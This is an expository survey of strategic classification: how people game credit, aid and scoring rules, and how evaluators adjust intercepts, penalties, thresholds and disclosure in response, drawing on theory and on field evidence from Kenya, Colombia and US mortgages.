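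An evaluator could try to reduce the difference by subsidizing the high-cost group, but Hu and colleagues show that this can leave both groups worse off. To extend the example, suppose the evaluator thinks rejecting a qualified applicant is the worse mistake, so it posts a cutoff of 6. It then subsidizes manipulation so that those who previously couldn't move can move 1 unit, and raises the cutoff to 7. Its error rate falls from 10% to 5%. But the subsidized applicants between 6 and 7, who used to get in without effort, now have to pay part of the cost of moving, and no additional applicants from their group get in. In the other group, applicants between 4 and 5 lose their places and those between 5 and 7 have to pay more.

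### When nearly everyone manipulates

If manipulation harms prediction because agents manipulate by different amounts, prediction can improve as manipulation becomes universal. Suppose a share q of agents raise a feature by exactly one unit, regardless of their true features, and the rest leave it unchanged. This adds q(1 − q) to the feature's variance, which is 0.25 when half the agents manipulate, 0.09 when 90% do, and zero when they all do.

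Gamba and Hennessy find this pattern in simulations of credit scoring. In one simulation, each borrower chooses whether to raise a feature by 0.2, at a cost drawn at random between 0 and 0.03. True features are spread evenly from 0 to 1.8, and the probability of repayment is 0.5 + bx, with b up to 0.25. The risk-free rate is zero, and the lender recovers half of the loan after a default. The lender publishes the clean coefficients, and Gamba and Hennessy then simulate the borrowers' responses and re-estimate the equation.

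As b rises, more borrowers manipulate. The squared prediction error of the re-estimated equation first rises above its clean level and then, over some ranges, falls as most borrowers start doing the same thing. The increase in error is only on the order of 0.00001, compared with a total of about 0.2, nearly all of which comes from the unpredictability of default itself. The simulation confirms the direction of the effect but gives no reason to expect it to matter much to a real lender.

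In a second set of simulations, borrowers can raise the feature by any amount m at a cost of m²/2. Prediction error now rises steadily with b. The re-estimated slope is steeper than the clean one because borrowers with weak scores gain more from each improvement and so pad more. When b = 0.25, a borrower with a true feature of 0 adds about 0.36, while one with a true feature of 1.8 adds about 0.13. The range of shown features shrinks from 1.8 to about 1.57, so the re-estimated slope has to be roughly 15% steeper, and the intercept falls to compensate. Hennessy and Goodhart's corrections leave positive slopes unchanged or make them flatter, because their agents value every increase in the prediction equally.

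Gamba and Hennessy find that the Nash and Stackelberg rules nearly coincide under quadratic costs. Their theory allows the cost parameter to vary across borrowers, but the simulations behind this finding, which use a logit model with true features from 0 to 1, give every borrower the same value. A borrower's shown feature therefore still reveals the true feature, so commitment has almost no information loss to prevent. Despite the apparent conflict, this is consistent with Frankel and Kartik's model, which implies that the two rules converge as differences in gaming ability disappear.

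An undated conference abstract listed by the Northern Finance Association appears to describe another version of the paper, possibly a later one. This version keeps the quadratic costs but lets borrowers differ in how much they care about interest rates. The re-estimated slope still overshoots unless these differences add enough noise. A lender who can commit here discourages manipulation by marginally lowering the slope and raising the intercept, which is closer to Frankel and Kartik's result.

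### What imputation can recover

Hennessy and Goodhart write that their algorithm, which imputes manipulation to the historical data before fitting the rule, has "the potential" to handle agents with different parameters. The first example tests this claim. The evaluator doesn't know which people in the historical data could have manipulated, but if it knows that half could, it can enter each person twice, once with the true feature and once with the feature raised by 2p. The average error on these data is (1 − p)² + p⁴, so the algorithm chooses a slope of 0.59, which is exactly the slope of Frankel and Kartik's committed rule.

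The algorithm therefore finds the best linear rule even when agents differ, but it cannot remove the remaining error of 0.29. Hennessy and Goodhart write that in Frankel and Kartik's setting, heterogeneity prevents the evaluator from eliminating the bias.

Even this partial success requires the evaluator to know how costs are distributed, not just the average response. An evaluator that assumed everyone had the average padding of p would keep a slope of 1 and have an error of 1. One that believed only a tenth of agents could manipulate would choose a slope of about 0.73, undercorrect the intercept, and have an error of about 0.53. Testing the rule on clean historical data would again reveal neither mistake.

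Once a rule is in force, the evaluator can learn something about the distribution of gaming ability from the features agents show. At a slope of 0.59, the variance of those features rises from 1 to about 1.35. If the true features haven't changed and are unrelated to gaming ability, the increase measures how unequally agents are padding.

But the evaluator still can't tell who is padding. At that slope, manipulators add about 1.18, so an agent who shows 1.5 could be honest or could be a manipulator with a true feature of 0.32. The rule has to give the same prediction in both cases. If the true features follow a bell curve centred on zero, the chance that this agent manipulated is about three in four. If the evaluator could identify the manipulators and was free to treat them differently, it could restore the slope to 1, subtract 2 from only their predictions, and have no error.

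An evaluator with several features can rely more on those that are harder to manipulate. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a credit score should give relatively more weight to the length of a borrower's credit history and less to the share of available credit the borrower is using, if the history is harder to change. According to Hennessy and Goodhart, Ball (2022) finds that the evaluator should underweight some features to deter manipulation and overweight others to keep the score right on average. The accuracy recovered depends on how well the less manipulable features predict the outcome.

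## The evaluator's objective and who pays for manipulation

Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician wants predictions close to the true amounts, and Hardt and colleagues' Jury wants as many correct decisions as possible. Neither objective counts what agents spend on manipulation, and both models assume that agents' efforts never change the true outcome. An evaluator that counts this spending, or whose agents can change the true outcome, will often want a different rule.

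### Large errors that are harmless and small ones that aren't

Suppose the outcome equals the true feature, the evaluator uses the shown feature as its prediction, and applicants at 6 or above are qualified. Four people apply in each of two years.

| Year | True features | Shown features | Mean squared error | Wrong decisions at the best cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2, 4, 7, 9 | 5, 4, 7, 12 | 4.5 | 0 of 4 |
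| Second | 3, 5.9, 6.1, 9 | 3, 6.2, 6.1, 9 | 0.02 | 1 of 4 |

In the first year, two applicants pad by 3 and the others don't pad. Even if the statistician lowers the intercept by 1.5, every prediction is still off by 1.5. A Jury can still classify all four applicants correctly with a cutoff of 6. In the second year, one applicant pads by only 0.3, which hardly affects the squared error. But that applicant now ranks above a qualified one, so no cutoff gets all four decisions right.

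Uneven padding harms the statistician equally wherever it occurs, and doubling it quadruples the squared error. The Jury suffers lasting harm only when padding moves people past others on the opposite side of the qualification line.

### A planner who counts the cost

Because the manipulation-proof rule predicts as well as the clean model, the statistician chooses the Ridge penalty λ as if nobody manipulated. But with quadratic costs, each agent still incurs a manipulation cost of t/(2c), where t is the sum of the squared slopes and c scales the cost. A larger λ reduces this cost by shrinking t.

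Hennessy and Goodhart compare the statistician with a planner who also cares about this spending. If E(λ) is the squared prediction error, the planner minimizes

w_E·E(λ) + w_C·t(λ)/(2c)

where w_E and w_C are the weights on error and on manipulation costs. The statistician stops raising λ where E′(λ) = 0. The planner stops where

E′(λ) = −(w_C/w_E)·t′(λ)/(2c)

The right-hand side is positive because t falls as λ rises. The planner therefore chooses a point where prediction error is increasing. If E is convex, that point must lie beyond the statistician's choice, so the planner chooses a heavier penalty than the statistician does (Proposition 3).

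For example, suppose the statistician has data on 100 people, a feature with a variance of 1, a true slope of 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 10. Ridge keeps a share k = 100/(100 + λ) of the least-squares slope. The expected squared error, excluding the noise itself, is k² + 4(1 − k)². The first term comes from sampling error and the second from shrinking the slope. If the least-squares slope is 2 and c = 4, each agent spends 0.5k² on manipulation.

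| | λ | Slope | Squared error | Manipulation cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistician | 25 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 1.12 |
| Planner with equal weights | 37.5 | 1.45 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 1.09 |

The planner accepts slightly worse predictions in exchange for a larger fall in manipulation costs. The planner can always improve on the statistician's optimum in this way, because a slightly heavier penalty there barely affects accuracy but still reduces manipulation. In this example, though, the total falls by less than 3%.

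In Proposition 3, the penalty serves to reduce agents' spending on manipulation, which lowering the intercept leaves unchanged. If some features are harder to manipulate than others, each feature adds its squared slope divided by 2c to that spending, with its own value of c. The planner would then want to penalize the easily manipulated features more heavily than the others.

### Averaging two models

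Evaluators often average several models to make predictions less sensitive to chance features of the data. In bagging, they draw random samples from the training data with replacement, fit a model to each and average the predictions. They can also average models fitted by different methods, such as Ridge and Lasso. With linear models, averaging the predictions amounts to averaging the slopes.

Hennessy and Goodhart show that averaging models also reduces manipulation costs. Suppose one model has slopes of (2, 0) and another has slopes of (0, 2), with c = 4 and γ = 2. Under either model alone, agents move one feature by 0.5 at a cost of 0.5, as before. The averaged model has slopes of (1, 1), so agents move each feature by 0.25 at a cost of 0.125 per feature, for a total cost of 0.25.

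Agents' total manipulation cost falls because, when costs are quadratic, one large change costs more than two changes half the size. For two models with equal sums of squared slopes, the reduction is Σ(bⱼ − b̃ⱼ)²/(4γc), where b and b̃ are their slopes, so it grows as the models differ more. The cost halves only if the models share no features, which Hennessy and Goodhart say happens often with Lasso on sparse data but essentially never with Ridge.

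The saving also depends on the exponent γ. When γ = 11, agents face a nearly hard limit on each feature, and averaging the same two models cuts the cost by only about 7%.

### What qualified applicants pay

Hennessy and Goodhart's planner adds up everybody's costs. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, count only those of qualified people. Their measure, social burden, is the lowest cost at which a qualified person could get accepted, averaged over all qualified people. It includes those who don't try because the cost exceeds the value of acceptance. Milli and colleagues prefer it to a measure of agents' utility because it doesn't assume that people respond optimally.

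The two measures can give different results, as in the earlier 0-to-10 example, where applicants qualify at 6, moving costs 1 per unit and acceptance is worth 2. *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (2025) also uses a third measure, welfare, which is the value of acceptance minus the cost of manipulation for all users, qualified or not.

| Cutoff | Error rate | Manipulation cost per applicant | Social burden per qualified applicant | Welfare per applicant |
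| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 20% | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.2 | 1.125 | 0.4 |

When the Jury raises the cutoff from 6 to 8, the total cost of manipulation stays the same but shifts from unqualified to qualified applicants. At 6, unqualified applicants between 4 and 6 incur an average cost of 1 each to get in. At 8, qualified applicants between 6 and 8 incur the same average cost. They are half of all qualified applicants, so the social burden is 0.5.

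Milli and colleagues prove that this transfer is unavoidable for a broad class of cost functions. In this class, raising one's apparent probability of being qualified has a cost, a larger increase has a higher cost, and lowering it has none. As in Hardt and colleagues' model, every rule is then equivalent to a single threshold, in this case on that probability. If nobody manipulated, the best threshold would be 0.5.

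Lowering the threshold below 0.5 can't improve accuracy, because it only admits additional people who are more likely than not to be unqualified. A Jury can therefore only do better than 0.5 by raising the threshold. Raising it never makes it easier for anyone to get in, and if accuracy changes, some people must have been shut out. Since everyone in the model has some chance of being qualified, the average cost to qualified people then rises.

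The abstract makes the stronger claim that any increase in the institution's utility increases social burden. The theorem supports this only for an institution that starts from 0.5. A Jury whose cutoff is too high can reduce both errors and burden by lowering it, as it does in the example by moving from 9 to 8.

Milli and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold between the naive one and the most accurate one, depending on what is at stake. After a natural disaster, for example, people in need of aid may find it very hard to change their features, so a strict threshold is cruel. But an aid organization with little to give can't ignore false claims.

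They also see social burden as a reason to prefer Nash fixed points to commitment. Under their assumptions, the fixed points form a range with the Stackelberg threshold at the top, so every other fixed point burdens qualified people less. Under a score rule, however, commitment lowers the burden when agents differ in gaming ability. In the first example from Frankel and Kartik's model, the average agent spends about 0.23 at the fixed point but only 0.17 under the committed rule, which has a flatter slope.

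Milli and colleagues illustrate the burden with 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled from 0 to 100. A score of 58 typically qualifies a borrower for prime-rate loans. They count borrowers as unqualified if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within the following 18 to 24 months, and assume that each extra point costs the same amount. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so raising the threshold increased the burden more for them than for the white borrowers. This gap grew faster when points cost more.

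The scores and repayments are real data and good evidence for the difference in scores, but they don't show how much anybody spent on raising a score. The costs are assumed, and once creditworthy members of one group have lower scores, a constant cost per point guarantees that a higher threshold will widen the gap.

The trade-off between accuracy and burden can also disappear if the evaluator doesn't disclose its exact rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies an evaluator that announces several possible linear classifiers and promises to use one of them. It assumes that users change their features only if every announced classifier would then accept them. Adding a classifier to a fixed set can never reduce the burden, but an evaluator that can choose the whole set may do better on both accuracy and burden. In one illustration with three classifiers, the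 evaluator separates the qualified from the unqualified perfectly, with little effort required of those who move, while the best fully disclosed linear classifier makes errors. The result depends on users preparing for the worst case, and users who gamble on the easiest classifier would respond differently.

### When effort changes the outcome

In the models discussed so far, people's effort changes their features but not the outcome the evaluator cares about. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the burden on qualified people might be acceptable if a rule also led unqualified people to improve. A pupil can raise a test score by learning the material, and a driver can lower an insurance premium by driving more carefully. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) identifies the fixed outcome as a key assumption of strategic classification and develops a learning method that drops it.

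Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, say that a rule incentivizes improvement if the average outcome rises after people respond to it, and gaming otherwise. Suppose a company favours programmers who contribute to open-source projects. The rule can raise skill if contributing makes people better programmers. But if skilled programmers simply contribute more, people who add contributions to get the job will be no more skilled than before. Past data may show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

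A rule can produce improvement even if it rewards a feature that has no effect on the outcome. In an example that Miller and colleagues solve, X affects the outcome and the outcome affects Z, but the evaluator rewards only Z. We can think of X as study, the outcome as skill and Z as a test score, which students can also raise directly through coaching on test technique. If study makes coaching easier, then under one choice of costs students raise their scores by 1.25 and their study by 0.75, which raises skill by 0.75. If study makes coaching harder to the same degree, scores still rise by 1.25 but study and skill fall by 0.75, so an evaluator who saw only the scores couldn't tell the two cases apart.

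Miller and colleagues prove that nobody can reliably design rules that incentivize improvement without solving a causal problem. Suppose someone had a procedure that always found such a rule when one existed. If they knew which variables were directly linked, but not which caused which, they could apply the procedure once to each link. It would find a rule exactly when the first variable affected the second, so it would reveal the direction of every link. Observational data alone generally can't reveal these directions, so the evaluator needs experiments or other knowledge of causes. The same difficulty affects Milli and colleagues' theorem, because an evaluator has to know which changes raise the outcome before it can construct the costs that the theorem assumes.

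In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) assume that the evaluator does know what each kind of effort achieves. Suppose a teacher sees a test score and a homework score, and students divide a fixed amount of time among studying, cheating on the test and copying homework answers. An hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to the relevant score, while an hour of study adds 2 points to both scores.

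If only the test counts, students cheat, because an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score and an hour of studying adds 2. If the test and homework each count for half the grade, students study, because an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. They study even though it isn't the fastest way to raise either score. The same is true for any weight on the test between one third and two thirds.

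The teacher has no such option if an hour of study adds only 1 point to each score. A student could get the same scores from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and would have 20 minutes left to raise them further, so no grading scheme that rewards higher scores can make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle, and that if any such scheme can make studying worthwhile, a weighted sum of the scores can too.

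This gives averaging another possible benefit. In the first case, a test-only rule and a homework-only rule both encourage dishonesty, but their average encourages study. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model no action improves the outcome, so averaging would only reduce the effort agents waste.

In *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2020), the evaluator instead aims to maximize people's average true quality. Quality is a weighted sum of features, but the evaluator sees only some of them. Changing one's features by a given distance is equally hard in every direction. Under a score rule, the evaluator should give the visible features the same relative weights that they have in true quality, and it doesn't need to know how people are distributed. A regression would often choose other weights, because it uses visible features to predict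 hidden ones, even when changing a visible feature doesn't change the hidden one.

Under a cutoff rule, only people just below the line make an effort, so the distribution matters. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with two visible features that contribute equally to quality. Everybody starts at 0 on one feature, while values of the other are spread evenly, say from −10 to 10. Suppose people will move at most 1 unit. A cutoff of 1 on the first feature makes everybody improve by 1 unit. A cutoff on the sum of the two features affects only the few people near the line, and the total improvement is at most a twentieth as large. The first rule raises quality more, even though it ignores a feature that is just as relevant and would help identify good applicants.

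A rising proxy is good news if the accompanying gain in outcomes outweighs the effort. With a clean model of 10 + 2x, a rise of 0.5 in the average feature should raise the average outcome by 1 if all of it is improvement and the slope measures a causal effect. If outcomes don't change, the rise in the feature is manipulation. An increase in the average outcome between 0 and 1 suggests a mixture, provided nothing else has affected outcomes.

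*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) shows that finding a rule that encourages only the right kinds of effort can be computationally hard, even for an evaluator who knows the costs and causal links. It also considers agents who know only part of the rule or of the causal links.

### Results that depend on the objective

A manipulation-proof rule remains useful under other measures of accuracy. A lender that cares about absolute errors, or about how many predictions fall on the right side of a threshold, gets the accuracy the clean model would have given. This holds only if agents' rewards rise with the prediction. If the lender uses the prediction only to accept or reject applicants, the applicants will respond to the cutoff instead, and the correction will no longer match their behaviour.

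A planner who counts manipulation costs still needs to correct the intercept, but wants flatter slopes. If effort improves the outcome, both adjustments can be mistakes. In the earlier example, where the clean model is 10 + 2x, agents raise the feature by 0.5 at a cost of 0.5. If this raises their outcomes by 1, the original rule is correct, and the corrected rule of 9 + 2x underestimates everyone by 1. A heavier penalty would flatten the slope and discourage effort that is worth more than it costs.

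In Hardt and colleagues' model, the Jury's problem still reduces to a single threshold when the Jury also counts agents' costs, because the lowest accepted cost level also determines the cost each agent incurs. The threshold itself changes. On the 0-to-10 scale, a Jury that also cares about social burden may prefer a cutoff between 6 and 8.

If effort brings real improvement, everybody between 4 and 6 becomes qualified when the cutoff is 6. The Jury then makes no errors, and 60% of applicants end up qualified. A cutoff of 8, which best protects the Jury against manipulation, also produces no errors, but only 40% end up qualified because those between 4 and 6 don't try to improve.

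The reduction to a single threshold also fails in this case. Suppose, as before, that a book costs 0.01 and a certificate from a weekend course costs 0.5. A school that requires 400 books and one that requires eight certificates admit the same families at the same cost. If pupils learn something on the courses but don't read the books, the school should require the certificates.

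## Evidence from people and firms that face scoring rules

Hennessy and Goodhart's score rule, Hardt and colleagues' cutoff rule, and the unequal costs that Frankel and Kartik study each produce a different pattern in the data.

| What to look for | Score rule, shared costs | Cutoff rule, shared costs | Unequal costs unrelated to the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in scores | Everyone, including those who already score well | Only agents just below the cutoff | Mainly agents with low costs |
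| Re-estimated equation | Lower intercept or different slopes, same fit | Average outcome dips at the cutoff | Flatter slope, worse fit |
| Distribution of scores | Shifted or stretched | Spike at the cutoff, gap below it | More spread out under a score rule, a smaller spike under a cutoff |
| Ranking accuracy | Unchanged | Ties at the cutoff, otherwise unchanged | Reduced |

No study appears to have tested the two models against each other on the same people. The available studies each examine one kind of rule, and they differ in who manipulates, what is at stake and how much the agents know.

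### Measuring manipulation costs in Kenya

The closest test of the score-rule model took place in Nairobi. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, gave 1,557 people an app that recorded over 1,000 facts about how they used their phones, such as how many calls they made and when they charged the battery. The app imitated those of digital lenders, who turn phone records into credit scores. About 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding at the time.

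Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so they paid people according to a prediction of a personal characteristic, such as income. The payment rose smoothly with the prediction, which makes this a score rule. Average weekly payments were similar to a typical digital loan, about $4.80.

The researchers first had to find out what manipulation costs. In control weeks, participants received the same reward however they used their phones, so the researchers could observe their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered each participant a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Most offers paid people to do more of something, but some deducted money for it.

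With quadratic costs, a person who earns p per action adds p/c actions. The experimenters chose p and observed the change in behaviour, so they could solve for c. If one cent per text leads people to send 29 more texts a week, c is 1/29. They estimated c this way for about 60 behaviours.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions a week at 1 cent each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
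| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting a text from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The order is plausible, since texts are easy to send and it is harder to make other people call. Some of the larger estimates are not meaningful as literal costs. The estimated cost of lengthening one's average call by a second was above three million, which shows only that the payments had no detectable effect on call length. Individual responses were also noisy. In a simple regression, a payment of one cent per text raised the number sent by 24.5, with a standard error of 16.1, but a joint test across behaviours gave strong evidence that people respond to payments.

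In the experiment, behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the payment, which supports Hennessy and Goodhart's assumption of quadratic costs. But costs varied between people, which contradicts their assumption that everyone faces the same costs. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found manipulation 9% easier on average, and someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. The behaviours that were easiest to change also varied most between people once the app paid for them.

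The sample may understate these differences because it contained no professional fraudsters. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a man who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out a digital lender's algorithm, then took $30,000 from the lender in a day.

### Building the adjusted rule

The researchers then built two rules for each characteristic. They fitted the ordinary rule by Lasso regression on natural behaviour. For the adjusted rule, they used the measured costs to add estimated manipulation to the same data, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's algorithm. Since the evaluator would not know each person's gaming ability, they drew several possible values for each person from the estimated distribution.

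Participants had to be able to read the rules on a small screen, so each rule used at most three behaviours. For income, the rules paid the following amounts in cents:

| | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Each text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |
| Fixed amount | 301 | 305 |

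The adjusted rule barely reduces the weight on calls but cuts the weight on sent texts by almost three quarters, because people can easily change how many they send. It also replaces received texts with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate.

These incentives were weak. At the estimated costs, a participant with typical gaming ability would respond to the ordinary income rule by sending about 11 fewer texts a week, receiving two more and making one more call. This would add about 5 cents to an average payment of $3.34, and under quadratic costs the effort would offset half of that gain. If everyone responded this way, the Goodhart bias would be too small to notice. The model still predicted a visible loss of accuracy for the income rule, and almost all of that loss must come from a minority who find manipulation far easier than the rest.

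### How the two rules performed

In the last phase, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a characteristic, to one of the two rules, and to secrecy or disclosure. Under secrecy, participants learned only that they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, having a high income. Under disclosure, they also saw the formula and a calculator with sliders for trying out different behaviour. Nobody who had seen a formula later received the secret version for the same characteristic.

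The table gives the typical error in the payment, measured as the square root of the mean squared error, over all characteristics and weeks.

| | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control weeks, no incentive to manipulate | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Model's prediction for a disclosed rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Measured, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Measured, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

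The ordinary rule was slightly better on clean data, but when participants knew the formula, the adjusted rule's error was 11% lower. The standard errors of the two figures under disclosure are $0.17 and $0.13, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. For income alone, the adjusted rule also did better under disclosure, with an error of $3.48 against $3.68. That difference could easily be noise, because there were fewer than 100 person-weeks for each rule.

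The cost model predicted the adjusted rule's error well but greatly overestimated how much participants would raise the ordinary rule's error. It predicted a rise of more than four dollars over the control level, while real participants raised it by about one dollar. This is a reason to trust the direction of the simulated results in this literature more than their size.

Lowering the intercept also couldn't have removed most of the extra squared error. Participants under the ordinary rule earned an average of 42 cents more than those under the adjusted rule. Even if the whole difference was overpayment, and all of it occurred in the weeks when people knew the formula, a uniform shift of that size would explain only about a tenth of the extra squared error. The rest must come from payments that were wrong by different amounts for different people, as we would expect from the table of predictions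 when costs are unequal.

The size of the adjusted rule's advantage may not carry over to other settings. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they preferred characteristics for which the two rules differed substantially, and warn that these may be unusually sensitive to manipulation. Phone behaviour was also a poor predictor, explaining less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so most of the error in every row of the table is unrelated to gaming.

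### The price of disclosure

Disclosing the formula raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues report an increase of only 9.3% for the adjusted rule, which is 59% smaller. Both percentages match a comparison with the ordinary rule's error under secrecy, which was $3.78. This is the right baseline for a lender that now keeps its rule secret and wants to know how much accuracy it would lose by switching to a published, adjusted rule. Compared with its own secret version, the adjusted rule's error rose by about 11%.

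Secrecy protected the ordinary rule in this experiment partly because participants had little chance to learn it, whereas a real lender's customers can share what they learn for years. Participants faced each characteristic only briefly, and the researchers kept those who had seen the formula out of the secret condition.

The main findings have been stable across versions of the paper. In the 2020 version, Björkegren and colleagues pooled three characteristics and reported errors under disclosure of $4.93 for the ordinary rule and $4.31 for the adjusted one. They estimated the loss from transparency at 23% and about 8%, respectively. The later version covers more characteristics and corrects some technical problems. For example, the rules that participants faced before 21 January 2020 used a miscalculated distribution of gaming ability. The researchers estimate that the median rule they deployed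 still achieved 90% of the improvement that the corrected one would have.

Few evaluators could run months of paid experiments before publishing a rule. However, in the 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues obtained almost the same costs when they used only one randomly chosen incentivized week per person. Asking people to guess the costs worked less well. For the behaviours in the income and intelligence rules, the guesses implied values of c between about 3.8 and 5.9, while the measured values ranged from 0.035 to 3.5. In simulations, a rule based on these guesses recovered most of the available improvement for income and none for intelligence.

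### A poverty score in Colombia

Colombia's government gave households a poverty score from 0 to 100 based on a survey of their living conditions, and those below a cutoff could get subsidized health insurance and other benefits. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found that a sharp jump appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the cutoff, around the time local officials learned the formula. Björkegren and colleagues report Camacho and Conover's estimate that the manipulation corresponded to 7% of the national health and social security budget. They also quote anecdotal evidence of families hiding their assets and "borrowing and lending children".

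The timing makes this good evidence for the cutoff model. The benefits already depended on the threshold before the officials knew the formula, but the officials could not aim for a precise score until they knew how each answer affected it. In this respect they resemble the New York teachers who raised pupils' marks.

The Colombian case departs from the model because the household received the benefit but an official could change the record. Camacho and Conover found a larger jump where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that the cost of manipulation depended on local politics as well as on a household's true score. If so, Hardt and colleagues' remedy of moving the threshold would have worked badly. A stricter threshold would have excluded poor households in towns where officials recorded honest answers, while officials elsewhere could have adjusted their records to meet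 it.

In Kenya, payments rose smoothly and most people made small changes, while in Colombia, scores clustered at a cutoff. The two cases also differ in the stakes, the country and the people doing the manipulating, so comparing them can't show that the form of the reward caused the difference. An experiment like the Kenyan one could test this directly by paying one random group in proportion to their predicted income and another a fixed sum for exceeding a threshold, with the same behaviours and disclosed weights for both. If the models are right, scores would shift generally in the first group and cluster at the threshold in the second.

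### Lenders who stopped asking

For default prediction, Gamba and Hennessy derive that once borrowers start manipulating a feature that predicts repayment, a lender who re-estimates the credit scoring equation should find a lower intercept, a lower slope or both than in unmanipulated data. They cite two studies, from 2010 and 2011, documenting that companies manage their reported earnings before issuing bonds. These studies show that firms inflate the figures lenders look at, but they don't establish whether all firms inflate them equally.

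A fall in the intercept can also have a cause that neither model includes. Rajan, Seru and Vig, in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied American subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006, when lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors. The investors saw recorded facts such as the borrower's credit score, but not what a loan officer might learn by talking to the applicant, which economists call soft information. A lender who planned to sell the loan therefore had less reason to collect soft information or act on it.

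Suppose 100 applicants have identical records. Eighty of them have a 5% chance of default, and 20 have a 30% chance because their jobs are insecure. A loan officer would discover this in an interview. If the lender interviews everybody and turns down those 20, 5% of its borrowers default. If it stops interviewing and lends to all 100, 10% default. The default rate for this kind of record has doubled even though every recorded fact is true and no borrower has changed anything.

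Rajan and colleagues found this pattern in the mortgage data. As lenders sold more of their loans, interest rates came to depend almost entirely on the facts that investors could see, and the rates predicted default less accurately. A model fitted to data from when lenders sold few loans predicted too few defaults in the later period, and its errors were largest for borrowers about whom soft information mattered most.

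This is Goodhart's law in its original sense, since a relationship collapsed after investors began to rely on it. But it was the lender who responded, by neglecting information that the measure left out. Hennessy and Goodhart's structural method would need a different set of agents and costs to predict that response. Adjusting the borrowers' records for padding would be a mistake, because the borrowers hadn't padded them.

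One of Gamba and Hennessy's results suggests how to tell the two causes apart. They prove that if a feature had no relationship to repayment in the clean data, manipulating it leaves the re-estimated equation unchanged, whatever rule the lender has posted. But if worse borrowers are getting loans, the average repayment rate falls, and so does the intercept of an equation that uses only such a feature. A lender could therefore choose a feature that doesn't predict repayment and re-estimate an equation that uses only that feature. A lower intercept would suggest a change in who is borrowing, or a recession, rather than padding.

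### Do people best-respond?

Both models assume that agents find the response that leaves them best off. The Kenyan experiment measured how people responded to a rule with several features, and their responses depended heavily on what they knew. When participants knew the formula, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, though only 17% did so by a statistically significant amount. When they knew only which characteristic the app was looking for, 38.5% went in the rewarded direction. People who tried to look rich without knowing the formula sent more texts and made fewer calls on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although these changes could be due to chance.

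Even without knowing a scoring formula, people can guess which way to change their answers when the direction is obvious. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in Indonesia by Banerjee and others (2018), where adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey. An expensive television clearly makes a household look less poor. Björkegren and colleagues also cite a study of fish vendors in Chile, where stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish could help vendors learn how inspections worked and evade them more effectively. A weak response in the first weeks of a rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule is safe from gaming.

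Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, suggest that people may misjudge a classifier even when they know its weights. In their model, agents overestimate the importance of some features and underestimate that of others, so they put effort into the wrong ones. Their user studies provide evidence that people have these biases. The evaluator may gain or lose as a result, because misdirected effort sometimes keeps unqualified people from passing and sometimes qualified ones.

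Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) build a more general model in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, based on prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices. Their agents give losses more weight than equal gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point and exaggerate small probabilities. Lv and colleagues identify two ways a classifier designed for rational agents can fail when it faces these agents instead.

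The first is over-defence, in which the evaluator guards against manipulation that never happens. For example, if applicants feel that manipulation costs twice as much as it does, they respond as they would if it really cost twice what the evaluator believes. On the earlier 0-to-10 scale, where applicants at 6 or above are qualified, a cutoff of 8 then wrongly rejects 10% of all applicants.

The second is under-defence, in which people manipulate more than the evaluator expected. If applicants overrate the value of acceptance and move up to 3 units, a cutoff of 8 admits everyone from 5 up, and again 10% of decisions are wrong. Lv and colleagues describe under-defence as agents overshooting the point where a rational agent would stop. With a single cutoff, though, overshooting does harm only if it admits people who would not have reached the cutoff had they acted rationally.

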